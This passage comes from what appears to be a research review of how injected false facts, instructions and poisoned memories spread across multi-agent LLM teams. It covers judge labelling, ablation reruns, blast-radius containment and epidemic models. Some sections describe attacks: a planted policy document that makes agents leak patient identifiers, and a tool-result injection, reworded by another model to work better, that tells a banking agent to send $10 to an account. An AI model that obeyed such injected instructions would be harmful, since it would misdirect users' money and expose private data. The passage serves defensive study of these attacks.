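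The simplest way to apply the definition is to search each output for the false words, but this can produce many false positives. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) placed false facts, preferences, instructions and personas in agents' prompts and tools, then labelled the responses both by keyword and with a second language model as judge. On the factual cases, the keyword search wrongly flagged 83% of the responses that the judge considered clean. An agent that corrects a falsehood usually repeats it, so an answer that says the capital of France is Paris and "NOT Lyon" still contains "Lyon". Over all 180 comparisons, agreement between the methods was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The two methods agreed more than 95% of the time on preferences, instructions and personas, probably because agents seldom quote those to reject them.

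The labelling method may have affected the paper's headline results. In Wang's comparison of 20 models, which measured adoption using keywords and text similarity, Llama-3.1-8B had an adoption rate of 100%. In a later experiment with judge labels, the same model adopted the planted content in 10 of 20 runs with no defence. Labelling errors could explain much of this gap, but perhaps not all of it, because the two experiments also used different mixes of cases.

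A judge can also make mistakes, and Wang did not check the judge, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, against human labels. Mazumder and Lia checked theirs, Claude 4.5 Haiku, on 224 examples that two people also labelled. The judge agreed with the people about as well as they agreed with each other on whether the agent had noticed the fault, how it had tried to recover and whether it had admitted uncertainty. The check did not cover whether the agent had passed the fault on, and the judge seems to have applied that label too often. DeepSeek succeeded in 105 of the 120 scenarios when scored by fixed rules, yet the judge labelled 55% of its runs as having passed the fault on. Mazumder and Lia treat that percentage as an upper limit.

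When a calculation can show whether a record used the false value, a fixed rule is safer than a judge. In the sales example, a short program can recompute the revenue from each figure and check which result a record matches. In other cases, the judge should receive the false claim, the true claim and the definition of adoption, including the exception for rejections. The experimenter should then check by hand a sample that includes corrections, since those are the most likely to be mislabeled.

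### Reliance that leaves no trace in the text

An agent can also depend on the planted content without repeating any of it, and a record that looks harmless can still carry that content's influence. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, showed this with hostility instead of a false fact. They ran 200 pairs of simulated online discussions among GPT-4o-mini agents. In each pair, a prompt told the first agent to respond with hostility in one run and constructively in the other. The later agents had neutral prompts in both runs, and each read a running summary of the discussion and the message it was answering.

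A toxicity filter scored every text from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the usual threshold for flagging. All the summaries passed, including those from the hostile discussions, whose average score was 0.085. A typical summary might report strong disagreement among the participants without repeating the insults. The replies that followed nevertheless scored 0.141 on average after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one. The study names the difference the sub-threshold propagation gap:

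gap = E[reply score | summary below 0.5, hostile start] − E[reply score | summary below 0.5, constructive start] = 0.140

Some of this gap came from the previous message, which the agents also saw and which could be openly hostile. When they saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, which is a better estimate of how much an innocent-looking record can influence agents. Redacting hostile messages before they entered the transcript or the summary reduced the gap to 0.0004, confirming that those messages were the source of the influence. Rewriting the finished summaries left the gap at 0.086.

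The effect was much weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, the other model tested. Its gap in the full set-up was 0.015, with a standard error of 0.008, so the effect might be close to zero. Tone may also survive summarizing more easily than a number does. For experiments on false facts, the lesson is mainly about method. An experimenter who scans the store for the false content and finds none has not shown that the store is free of its influence. Detecting that influence requires a comparison with the paired clean run.

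### Removing the entry and rerunning

The most direct test of dependence is to take the entry out and see whether the effect disappears. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) turned this into a procedure for tracing harm to its source in a document store that three agents share. In their experiments, one planted document imitated a company policy and led the agents to put forbidden personal identifiers in their reports. The procedure has three steps:

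1. Run the agents several times and confirm by majority vote that the harm occurs. If it doesn't, stop, because there is nothing to trace.
2. Remove the document that the agents retrieve most often, run them several times again and take another vote. If the harm has gone, that document was the cause.
3. Otherwise put the document back and try the next most retrieved one.

The repeated runs matter because a single rerun might come out clean by luck. The harm was reproduced in 24 of the 25 scenarios with a planted document, and the procedure identified the right document in 21 of those 24 (87.5%). It raised no false alarms in 14 scenarios without a planted document. Both samples are small. The 25 scenarios used only eight different documents, and no false alarms in 14 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about one in five.

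All three misses involved gpt-oss-20b and health records. The model kept producing patient identifiers after the planted document was removed, which Ahad and colleagues attribute to the clinical vocabulary that had built up in the store. In a related test, they found that the same model sometimes produced such identifiers with no planted document. In such cases, removing the entry can't isolate its effect unless the experimenter also knows how often the behaviour occurs in a clean run.

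Removing one record at a time can also miss the cause of an error when derived records repeat the false value. Suppose the false sales figure is in both the original entry and revenue record D1. If only one is removed, the other keeps the report wrong, so neither appears to have affected it. An experimenter who planted the fault can avoid this by using the dependency log to remove the entry together with everything derived from it.

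In a planted-fault experiment, the experimenter already knows the cause and needs to test whether a particular step depended on it. They can take the exact input that an agent received at that step, make a second version with the false figure and any values calculated from it corrected, and run only that step perhaps twenty times with each version. If the planner books the bigger warehouse in 18 of 20 runs with the false figure and in 2 of 20 with the true one, the decision depended on the figure. Correcting the figure is better than deleting the record, because missing information may itself change what an agent does.

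This test takes a lot of compute, so it is worth running mainly for exposed agents whose output doesn't mention the false figure but might depend on it. Outputs that openly assert the figure need no rerun.

### Effects that come from the experiment itself

Even a careful experiment can fail to measure its main effect if it has no clean condition. In *Be Careful Who You Trust* (September 2026), Liu, Dalton and colleagues had groups of agents play a game of trust, using seven models including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the main version, five agents take turns choosing "stag" or "hare" and post their choices to a public transcript that all of them read. Choosing stag earns an agent 4 points if at least three agents choose it, and nothing otherwise. Choosing hare always earns 2 points.

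The software "corrupted" some agents by reversing their choices after they had made them. Each reversed choice went into the transcript with a newly written justification and counted towards the result. The group succeeded in 97.2% of rounds with one corrupted agent out of five, and in 12.3% with four.

Most of that drop comes directly from the reversals, not from agents choosing to cooperate less. If all five agents choose stag and the software reverses four of those choices, only one stag remains and the round fails whatever the agents believed. Liu and colleagues therefore also scored the choices before reversal. By that measure, success fell only from 97.2% to 77.8%.

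The original choices are still not a clean baseline, as Liu and colleagues point out, because agents who chose later had already read the reversed choices of those before them. The five-agent game was never run without corrupted agents, so the 97.2% might equal the clean rate or fall below it, and the effect of the first corrupted agent is unknown. In a shared store, the experimenter's own edit can also be mistaken for an effect on the agents if the final report simply prints the wrong number from the altered record.

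Averages can also mislead, because a few runs may account for most of the effect. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* reports tests in which llmmas-otel delayed one event by one second in ChatDev, a team of agents that write software together. Each condition covered 30 programming tasks, run five times each. The tests measured amplification, which is the extra running time divided by the length of the delay.

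| Delayed event in ChatDev | Mean amplification | Median amplification |
|---|---|---|
| First model call in planning | 48.1 | 13.9 |
| Message from planner to coder | 59.2 | 6.6 |

One second of delay at the first model call appeared to add 48 seconds by the mean, but 14 by the median. Which delay looks worse also depends on whether we compare means or medians. A few very long runs could produce this pattern, so a study should show the whole distribution, or at least the median next to the mean.

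The delay probably did not cause most of the extra time either. A pause doesn't change the text that the agents read, but ChatDev's agents hold long conversations whose length can vary from run to run. In a simple two-agent workflow with only two model calls, the mean amplification was between 1.05 and 1.30. Calculating the same ratio for two sets of clean runs, treating one set as if it had contained a delay, would show how much of the 48 is ordinary variation.

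Scores in the hostility experiment were similarly lopsided. Replies after a hostile start averaged 0.141, but the top 5% of messages from the later agents scored above 0.93. The typical effect was small, but a few replies were openly abusive.

### Labelling the six-agent log

To apply these labels to the sales example, suppose each unit sells for $20, so the analyst's revenue record D1 lists $2.1 million instead of $210,000. The planner reads D1 and writes D2, an instruction to present the quarter as a record one. The table shows what each agent received, whether it adopted the false content, and whether a keyword search for "105,000" would flag its output.

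| Agent | What it received | What it wrote | Exposed? | Adopted? | Flagged by keyword? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Nothing derived from the entry | Unrelated notes | No | No | No |
| Analyst (step 6) | The planted entry | D1: revenue of $2.1 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| Planner (step 9) | D1 | D2: present the quarter as a record | Yes | Yes | No |
| Writer (step 11) | D1 | A draft that gives revenue as $2.1 million | Yes | Yes | No |
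| Checker (step 13) | The planted entry and the source document | A warning that 105,000 should be 10,500 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Publisher (step 16) | D2 | A final report that announces a record quarter | Yes | Yes | No |

Of the five agents exposed to the false content, four adopted it. That count is needed to calculate coverage, the share of agents that have adopted the content by a given step. The keyword search misses all four and flags only the checker, the one exposed agent that did not adopt it.

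The analyst and the writer are easy to label, because their revenue figure is ten times too high. The planner and the publisher never state a figure, so labeling them requires a rerun with D1 corrected to $210,000. In the rerun, the planner should no longer call for a record quarter, and without that instruction the publisher should no longer announce one. If the publisher still announced a record quarter, perhaps because its prompt asks for an upbeat tone, it would count as exposed to the error but not as having adopted it.

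Comparing paths would have found the problem late. If the checker in the clean run also opens the source document and approves the figure, the two runs have the same signatures until step 13, when the checker in the run with the injected error raises a warning. By then three agents had adopted the false content, the first seven steps earlier.

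## Measuring spread across agents in one run

Once each agent has a label for exposure and adoption, an experimenter can measure how far the false sales figure spread. This is usually called the *blast radius*. No single number captures it, because a planted entry can change agents, steps, records and outputs, and it may change many of one but few of another.

### Counting the six-agent log

| Count | What it includes | In the sales example |
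|---|---|---|
| Agents exposed | Agents whose input contained the planted entry or something derived from it | 5 of 6 |
| Agents adopting | Agents whose output asserted the false content or depended on it | 4 of 6 |
| Steps | Steps after the planting at which an agent adopted the false content | 4 of 16 (steps 6, 9, 11 and 16) |
| Derived records | Stored items based on the planted entry | 2 (D1 and D2) |
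| Outputs | Documents that carry the false content | 2 (the draft and the final report) |

The adoption rate depends on the denominator, since the four agents that adopted the error are 67% of the team but 80% of those exposed. One of the two agents that read the planted entry adopted the error, compared with all three that saw only derived content. Those three never saw the figure 105,000, so they had less reason to be suspicious.

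Steps are the easiest count to dilute with unrelated work. The four affected steps are 25% of the 16 that followed the planted error, but they would be about 4% if the agents had gone on to do 80 more unrelated steps. Counting every step that differed from the clean run would instead raise the share to 7 of 16, because it would add the checker's warning, the restored entry and the recomputed D1, all of which helped repair the damage.

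The two derived records would be 5% of a store with 40 records, but they could also be 100% of the records derived from the sales figure. One of the two affected outputs is the only report the team had to deliver. A study should therefore publish each raw count with the total it is out of.

Coverage adds the order of events:

*S*(*t*) = (agents that have adopted by step *t*) / (all agents)

In the example, coverage is 0 through step 5, 1/6 from step 6, 1/3 from step 9, 1/2 from step 11 and 2/3 from step 16.

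This version of coverage can't fall, because an agent that has adopted the error stays in the count. *From Spark to Fire* counts agents whose current output relies on the error, so its coverage can fall when agents drop the error. The two versions give the same value until agents begin to correct the error.

### How far a fault has spread when the alarm goes off

In a live system, someone has to act before the run ends, so it matters how far a fault has spread by the time anyone notices it. For *AIRLOCK* (November 2026), Zhan, Forough and colleagues built software that logs messages, reads and external actions across a team of agents. They use "blast radius" to mean the spread of one agent's faulty output to other tasks and, through them, to actions in the outside world.

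When an alert identifies a faulty output, the software follows the log forward. It marks that output as tainted, along with any item that used a tainted item after the latter became tainted. A task that read a file before the error got into it is not marked.

This method counts exposure to an error, because the software treats an agent as having used all of its inputs unless the agent declares which ones it used. In one trial, three coding assistants revised a document together, and a reviewer received an outdated version three times. The software marked 11 of the 22 entries on their shared board as tainted, though some of those entries may not have relied on the outdated text. In the sales example, this method would count the checker that caught the error along with the agents that accepted it.

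Zhan and colleagues measured spread in a smart-home service with three agents. A planner supplies a device schedule at the start. An assistant answers users, switches a lamp when they ask, and carries a shared memory from one request to the next. A third agent runs two other devices and never reads the schedule. The researchers corrupted one schedule entry and triggered an alert 15 seconds after the assistant had started work. By then, the fault had typically reached 15 of 81 tasks. The assistant had sent seven lamp commands based on it and would send 13 more unless someone intervened.

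In seven other workflows, 5 tasks were typically tainted by the time of a late alert, or 48% of those the fault would eventually reach. A count taken at the alert can therefore miss about half of the affected tasks. Cancelling queued actions at that point would have stopped only 1 of the 76 harmful actions that were still preventable, because the agents that would take the others had not yet run.

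The table shows how different responses to the late alert affected the smart-home service. The figures are averages over five runs and cover only what happened after the alert.

| Response | Lamp commands based on the bad schedule | Answers based on it | Commands from the unaffected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block the faulty output at its source | 13 | 33 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 33 | 0 |
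| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Full quarantine | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Optimized cut | 0 | 32.6 | 10 |

Blocking the source had no effect because the assistant had already read the schedule. Zhan and colleagues designed the responses in the last two rows. Full quarantine pauses every tainted task and holds its outputs. The optimized cut treats running tasks as a network and looks for the least disruptive set of holds and withdrawn permissions that separates tainted work from the actions the operator chose to protect. It considers only measures that can take effect in time.

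Here the operator had protected device commands but not answers to users, so the optimized cut reduced the blast radius to zero by one measure and left it almost unchanged by another. No response produced a correct answer after the late alert, because the error was already in the assistant's memory.

Stopping the faulty agent's team worked as well as full quarantine in this service, but not in the other workflows. Across 54 runs of those workflows, stopping the team prevented all later harm in only 15, while full quarantine and the optimized cut prevented it in all 54. Quarantine kept a median of 83% of the healthy work at risk, and the optimized cut kept 100%.

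Most of the controlled tests used scripted workers as agents, so they show how a system's wiring carries a fault, not whether a language model would accept it. Zhan and colleagues also ran a version with real models, in which agents prepare meeting rooms from a shared calendar. They used Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT 6.1 sol, Gemini 4 and Opus 5.5, plus a team that mixed Opus and Qwen. The fault was a false booking in what one agent read from the calendar, and that agent adopted it in every faulted run, including all 80 with Qwen. When the false booking reached the planner at the top, at least six other Qwen agents then worked from it.

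In 20 runs without containment, the teams running on Gemma and the cloud models carried out 75 wrong lamp commands and announcements after the alert. With either form of containment, no team carried out any. When the planner had read the false booking, full quarantine left all six user questions unanswered, while the optimized cut let the assistant answer five of them correctly.

These results assume a good alert, since in the main comparisons the experimenters triggered it themselves and it named the true source. The software also needs to keep up with its own log. In a stress test with 63 agents, the log fell up to 91 seconds behind in typical readings, and only 1 of 22 runs avoided further harm.

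### One false notice in six frameworks

*From Spark to Fire* (March 2026) measured coverage in teams built with six open-source agent frameworks. The experimenters put a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the prompt of the agent that acts first. From there, the fault could spread through whatever the framework lets agents share, such as a common conversation or a set of project documents.

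| Framework | Topology | Agents | Average final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

Coverage rose one agent at a time in the chains. In the stars, it jumped once the central agent had adopted the notice and passed it to the workers. In the meshes, where every agent reads the same conversation, coverage was complete within three steps. Several teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but that alone did not stop the spread.

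The teams are very small, so 100% means that two or three agents accepted something from a colleague. The paper doesn't name the model used for the agents themselves, so their capability is unknown. It is also unclear how much evidence they had against the notice. An agent might reasonably believe in a data migration if it heard about it from the colleague in charge of the task.

In both star frameworks, the infection rate was 100% when the notice started with the central agent. When it started with a worker, the rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The central agent controls what the workers see, so it can spread an error to all of them or keep one worker's error from reaching the rest.

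The worker figures are hard to reconcile with the definition of coverage, though. In a team of four, coverage reaches 25% as soon as one worker repeats the notice in its own output. Averages below 25% probably mean either that the seeded worker often didn't repeat the notice, perhaps because the central agent never called on that worker, or that the percentages measure something else.

In a separate set of tests, the experimenters inserted a false claim as a single message and checked whether the final product contained the error. They used three sets of 20 tasks and ran each task three times. When the claim was plainly worded, the error mostly did not appear in the final product. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it appeared in 46.7% of runs. When the experimenters framed the claim as authoritative, the error appeared in 76.7% to 100% of runs in five of the frameworks,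 and in 31.7% to 51.7% in CrewAI.

The contrast between the notice and the plain claim suggests that the 100% figures are due in large part to the fault's privileged position in an agent's instructions, but the two experiments also used different content and different measures of success. Neither experiment tested a planted entry in a shared store, which would probably fall somewhere in between. It lacks the authority of an instruction, but agents may trust it as their own team's record.

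CrewAI and LangGraph also differ even though both use a star topology, so who receives whose output explains only part of how far errors spread. How a framework words its handoffs and selects what to forward may matter as much.

### A model of the spread

*From Spark to Fire* also offers a mathematical model, borrowed from the study of epidemics. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* is relying on the error in round *t*. Coverage is the average of these probabilities. The pattern of communication is a table of zeros and ones, *A*, in which *a*ᵢⱼ = 1 if agent *i* reads agent *j*'s output. Two more numbers describe the agents:

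- β is the probability that one adopting agent's output leads a given reader to adopt the error in the next round.
- δ is the probability that an agent that has adopted the error drops it in the next round.

Consider an agent that has not adopted the error. Agent *j* converts it with probability β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*), and so fails with probability 1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*). If the attempts are independent, the probability that they all fail is the product of these terms. One minus that product is the probability that at least one succeeds. Adding the agents that already hold the error and keep it gives the update rule:

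*s*ᵢ(*t*+1) = (1 − δ)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) · [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − β*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ(*t*))]

In this example, six agents all read each other, and one starts with the error. The parameters are β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the values fitted to a fully connected team of five.

| Round | Agent that started with the error | Each of the other five | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
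| 2 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

In round 1, each of the other five agents receives the error from one agent and adopts it with probability 0.37. In round 2, an agent that did not adopt it can receive it from all five others. The probability that none of them passes it on is (1 − 0.37 × 0.975) × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37)⁴, or about 0.35, so the agent adopts the error with probability 0.65. Coverage levels off at about 0.97.

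The assumption that attempts are independent is doubtful for a shared store. If five agents copied one planted entry, a sixth receives the same evidence five times. Agents built on the same model may also share blind spots, so one that rejects the claim from one agent may reject it from all of them.

The model also leads to a simple test of whether an error will grow. While every *s* is small, the product is close to 1 − βΣⱼ*a*ᵢⱼ*s*ⱼ and the factor (1 − *s*ᵢ) is close to 1. Writing the probabilities as a list **s**, the rule becomes

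**s**(*t*+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)*I* + β*A*] **s**(*t*)

where *I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged. Repeated multiplication by *A* stretches a list by a factor that settles down to the spectral radius ρ(*A*), the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues. The error therefore grows by about 1 − δ + βρ(*A*) per round. This exceeds 1 when

βρ(*A*) > δ

For *n* agents that all read each other, ρ(*A*) = *n* − 1. In the six-agent example, βρ(*A*) is 0.37 × 5 = 1.85, far above 0.025. Since δ is a probability and can't exceed 1, no amount of forgetting or self-correction would satisfy the test. To prevent growth, the agents would need to have fewer connections or be much more sceptical, with β below 0.005.

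In a team this small, the approximation fails by the second round. It multiplies coverage by 2.825 each round, which correctly takes it from 0.17 to 0.47 but then to 1.33, and coverage can't exceed 1. The approximation assumes that every *s* is small, which is already untrue when coverage is one agent in six.

### Why the growth condition fails for a chain

In a one-way chain, each agent reads only the one before it. An error moves one place per round until it reaches the last agent, which no other agent reads. Repeated multiplication by *A* therefore eventually gives zero, so ρ(*A*) = 0 and the condition βρ(*A*) > δ cannot hold, however readily the agents accept errors. The chain in *From Spark to Fire* nevertheless reached a coverage of 0.92.

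Its Appendix A confirms that the chain was one-way, with five agents, each linked only to the next. A variant with some random backward links, which can raise ρ(*A*), ended at a lower coverage of 0.82.

The update rule itself works in this case. With the values fitted to the chain, β = 0.92 and δ = 0.005, and the error starting at the first agent, it gives coverages of 0.20, 0.38, 0.57, 0.75 and 0.93. The shortcut condition fails because it tests whether an error can sustain itself round after round. An error can spread through a chain without sustaining itself this way, because it has to reach each agent only once and the agents hardly ever drop it. The same applies to any team whose information flows only forward, including the LangChain and MetaGPT teams that reached 89.2% and 100%.

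Appendix A also weakens the evidence for the model as a whole:

- **The tracer was a random codeword.** An agent counted as infected if its output contained the exact string. That measures copying, and an agent has little reason to correct a string that makes no claim, so a fitted δ close to zero is unsurprising.
- **The model started late.** The fit gave every agent the same starting probability, equal to the observed coverage in round 1. The first agent in a chain reads nobody, so in the model its probability can only fall. To reach an average of 0.92, the starting value has to be at least 0.6. Most of the spread would then have happened before the model began to predict anything.
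- **There was little to fit.** Two adjustable numbers had to match four average values per topology. A close match is easy to get under those conditions.

A further fit, to logs from the tests with false claims, had an average mean squared error of 0.029, a typical miss of about 17 percentage points of coverage. The paper describes its risk indicator, the ratio βρ(*A*)/δ, as a heuristic, "not a deployment guarantee or calibrated risk predictor". The update rule is useful for thinking about how connections, credulity and correction interact. The growth condition is safe to use only for large teams with feedback loops, and nobody has yet calibrated it even for those.

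### Stage by stage through a pipeline

Measuring each stage separately avoids the need for a formula. Wang, whose comparison of keyword and judge labels appears above, did this for a chain of four agents called Planner, Executor, Specialist and Validator. All four ran on GPT-4o-mini, with separate prompts and contexts. In 100 runs across five scenarios, Wang injected false or unwanted content only at the Planner, and a language-model judge labelled each agent's output.

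| Stage | Runs with contaminated output |
|---|---|
| Planner | 40 of 100 |
| Executor | 47 of 100 |
| Specialist | 72 of 100 |
| Validator | 75 of 100 |

Wang describes this as amplification by a factor of 1.9. Judging by the other published counts, the increase seems to come from runs where the content appeared only after the Planner's step, rather than from each agent making the previous agent's error worse. At least one agent was contaminated in 78 runs, and in 38 of those the Planner's own output had looked clean. All four agents were contaminated in 39 runs, so when the Planner's output showed the content, the rest of the chain nearly always did too.

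One possible explanation is that some content shows only when an agent has a task that calls for it. For example, a planner told to prefer Python may write an ordinary plan, and the preference appears only when the next agent has to choose a language. Another possible explanation is that the judge missed subtle signs in the Planner's output. In either case, checking only the agent that received the fault would have found it in 40 runs and missed about half of the affected runs.

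The measured spread also depends on what is counted. When Wang added a check at each handoff that compared outputs with trusted references, contamination of the Validator, which produces the final output, fell from 75% to 0%, but at least one agent was still contaminated in 60% of runs.

### Predicting spread from single agents

Running every team with every fault is expensive. In a November study, Yu and colleagues tried to predict how a whole team would react from measurements of each agent on its own. Their model, REPA, starts from pairs of runs, one clean and one altered. For each agent, a language model scores from 0 to 1 how much the input and output each differ between the two runs on four kinds of error, including factual errors and hallucination.

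REPA then estimates how changes in what each agent receives combine into a change in its input, and how that change alters its output. Suppose that, for one kind of error, an analyst's output typically changes 0.8 times as much as its input, and a planner's changes 0.5 times as much. If the planner reads only the analyst's output, a change of 0.6 in the analyst's input should change the planner's output by about 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. When an agent reads the outputs of several others, REPA takes a weighted sum of the changes in those outputs, using estimated weights.

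For a whole workflow, the calculation is

**y** = *C*(*I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ)*MB***z**

Here **z** is the change at the source, and *B* maps it to the inputs of the agents that receive it. *M* converts changes in input into changes in output. *W* carries a change along one link, so *W*² covers two links and *W*ᴸ covers the longest path. *C* selects the final output, and **y** is the predicted change in that output.

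Yu and colleagues treat every call to an agent as a separate point, so a loop of three rounds becomes a longer one-way path. The graph of every run then has a spectral radius of zero, and the error that reaches the end is a finite sum over paths. This method handles the chain for which the growth condition failed, and it describes an experiment that stops after a fixed number of steps better than unbounded growth does.

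The tests used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in six kinds of workflow, including a sequence, a debate, a hierarchy and a mesh. For wider coverage, the team built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions with supporting texts. Three of its ten parts come from existing sets of questions that require combining several documents. The other seven cover subjects such as photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and blockchain. Each part has 100 questions for fitting the model, 20 for validation and 30 for testing, and no set of source facts appears in more than one group.

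REPA ranked conditions by how strongly the error came through. Across the three Qwen models, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured rankings, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. Knowing how each agent responds and how the agents connect evidently helps predict the ranking.

A rank correlation shows that REPA can rank set-ups by vulnerability, but not that it predicts the size of the effect accurately. The scores measure changes in content, not adoption rates or probabilities of failure. The fitted values come from paired runs of the workflow being studied, so an experimenter with a new team of agents would have to inject faults into it before REPA could predict anything.

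The predictions can also guide improvements. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent REPA picked raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points over no retrieval and used 16% more tokens. That comparison alone doesn't separate the effect of choosing the right agent from the effect of having evidence at all.

### Spread or just exposure?

All of these counts can mislead if several agents received the error directly, because those agents may not have influenced one another. To measure influence, an experimenter needs a control group of agents that have the same exposure but do not communicate.

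*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that debated with a control group that answered separately. In the debates, three agents discussed a question for up to five turns, and zero to three of them had a false passage in their prompts. In the control, three copies of the same model answered separately, the same number of them saw the passage, and the majority answer was used. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. Because the fault was in the prompts, the experiment did not test a shared store. The debates used only passages that two judge models had confirmed as pointing to a wrong answer.

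With one misinformed agent out of three, debate was never significantly better than a vote without discussion. On questions of moral judgement, it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debaters decided by vote. Debates with one misinformed agent can look robust because the other two agents outnumber it, but a vote without discussion benefits just as much from that majority.

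When two or three agents had read the passage, debate instead beat the silent vote by up to 24 points with GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. With Llama-3.3-70B, debate helped on fewer tasks and did worse than the vote on a test of common-sense reasoning. Debate can evidently help agents recover from a shared falsehood, though not reliably.

Becker and colleagues also measured influence between individual agents. Their adoption rate is the probability that an agent without the false passage, after disagreeing with another agent in one turn, gives that agent's answer in the next. This is narrower than adoption as used so far, because it counts only changes of answer that follow a disagreement.

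By this measure, misinformed agents were no more persuasive than other dissenting agents, and they were usually less persuasive from the first turn to the second. This is partly because dissenting agents without the passage are usually right. But misinformed agents disagreed with a given colleague in 50% to 93% of cases, compared with 7% to 39% for other agents. As a result, agents switched to a misinformed agent's answer more often overall, at 0.17 to 0.53 times per debate, compared with 0.03 to 0.15 for another dissenter's answer.

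A single coverage curve does not show whether an error spread because each contact was persuasive or because there were many contacts. More sceptical agents would help in the first case, while limiting how often the error comes up may do more good in the second. An experiment on a shared store should therefore include a third condition besides the paired runs, in which the same agents read the planted entry but cannot see each other's work.

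### The claim about 87% of decisions in four hours

Outside the research literature, Intelligibberish's *Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail Up to 87% of the Time* (2026) gives a far more dramatic figure, stating that a cascading failure can compromise 87% of downstream decision-making within four hours. Writers often attribute the number to Galileo, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents.

The origin of the four-hour claim remains unclear. Galileo's (2025) guide to agent failures illustrates a cascade with a hypothetical example rather than a measurement: an inventory agent invents a product and then calls four other systems to price, stock and ship it. Wells's post on the company's blog, *Why Multi-Agent AI Systems Fail and How to Fix Them*, gives failure rates of 41% to 86.7% for multi-agent systems. The upper figure rounds to 87%, but it describes how often systems fail, not how many later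 decisions one fault corrupts. Intelligibberish's article uses 87% in both senses, once in its title and once in its text, so someone may have confused the two. That is a guess, and an experiment behind the claim may exist.

The number can't be compared with any result in this field until someone finds its source, because nobody can tell which system it describes, where the fault entered, what counted as a compromised decision or how many decisions there were. The four-hour period is equally uninformative unless we know how often the agents act. In the smart-home service, a fault reached 15 tasks in 15 seconds, while a team that acts once a day would take no steps in most four-hour periods.

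## Measuring spread through a memory that agents keep writing to

Many multi-agent systems keep a shared memory from one task to the next, and their agents add to it as they work. A false sales figure can then spread through the stored records as well as through the agents, so an experimenter has to count the affected records and agents.

### The write-and-retrieve loop

If the six agents in the sales example kept such a memory, the error could grow like this:

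1. The analyst searches the memory for sales data and retrieves the false entry of 105,000 units.
2. It answers from that entry and reports revenue of $2.1 million.
3. The software stores the answer as a new record.
4. A week later, the planner searches for the same quarter. It retrieves the original entry, the analyst's record or both, and stores a plan based on them.
5. The next agent can retrieve any of the three.

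Each time an agent stores a record derived from a false one, later searches become more likely to return a false record. Suppose the memory holds 20 records about the quarter, one of them false, and a search returns five at random. The chance of retrieving the false record is 25%. Once three agents have each stored a record derived from it, 4 of the 23 records are false, and the chance of retrieving at least one of them is 65%.

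Coverage, the share of agents that have adopted the false content, doesn't measure this growth. Once every agent has adopted the error, coverage stays at 100%, whether the memory holds three derived records or three hundred. But the number of derived records affects what a newly added agent will read and how much someone would have to clean up.

Four studies have measured parts of this loop, but only one had a team of agents sharing a memory. Two followed a single agent, and in the fourth, an agent read what another had left behind.

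### Sessions that retrieve the original, a derived record or both

*MemoryDojo*, the November 2026 benchmark for poisoned memories, traces how planted content gets back to the agent. The benchmark takes all later sessions in which the agent retrieved that content and reports the share in which it came from only the original entry, only derived records, or both.

Suppose ten later sessions retrieve the false sales figure:

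| What the agent retrieved | Sessions | Share | If someone deletes only the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original entry | 5 | 50% | Clear |
| Only derived records | 3 | 30% | Still affected |
| Both | 2 | 20% | Still affected |

Deleting the original record clears five sessions and leaves five affected. The number still affected may be higher if a search always returns the five best matches, because deleting one record frees a place that a derived record may fill.

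The benchmark follows one agent through a series of tasks. Each task runs in a fresh session, so only the memory connects them. The experimenters add an instruction once, in a tool result during the first session. In the banking tasks, for example, this instruction tells the agent to send $10 to a particular account. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems, in 93 series of 3 to 35 tasks. For the last column, another model had repeatedly reworded the instruction to make it more effective.

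| Memory system | Only original | Only derived | Both | Only original, reworded instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60% | 8% | 32% | 37% |
| Graphiti | 82% | 5% | 13% | 63% |
| Letta | 77% | 2% | 21% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 78% | 1% | 21% | 54% |
| Memora | 62% | 7% | 31% | 48% |

Depending on the system, derived records reached the agent in 18% to 40% of the affected sessions with the plain instruction and in 37% to 63% with the reworded one.

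These shares don't show how many sessions retrieved planted content at all. With the plain instruction, the agent retrieved it in 90% of later sessions with A-MEM but in only 33% with Graphiti. So about 36 of every 100 later sessions retrieved a derived record with A-MEM, and about 6 with Graphiti. A study should publish this rate across all later sessions next to the shares.

The shares probably understate how fast content can spread in some other systems. *MemoryDojo* leaves retrieved memories out of what it saves after each session, so the instruction enters a new record only if it appears in the agent's own work. Software that saved the whole prompt would copy the instruction every time the agent retrieved it. The count may also miss derived records that no longer resemble the instruction, such as the planner's note to present the quarter as record-breaking.

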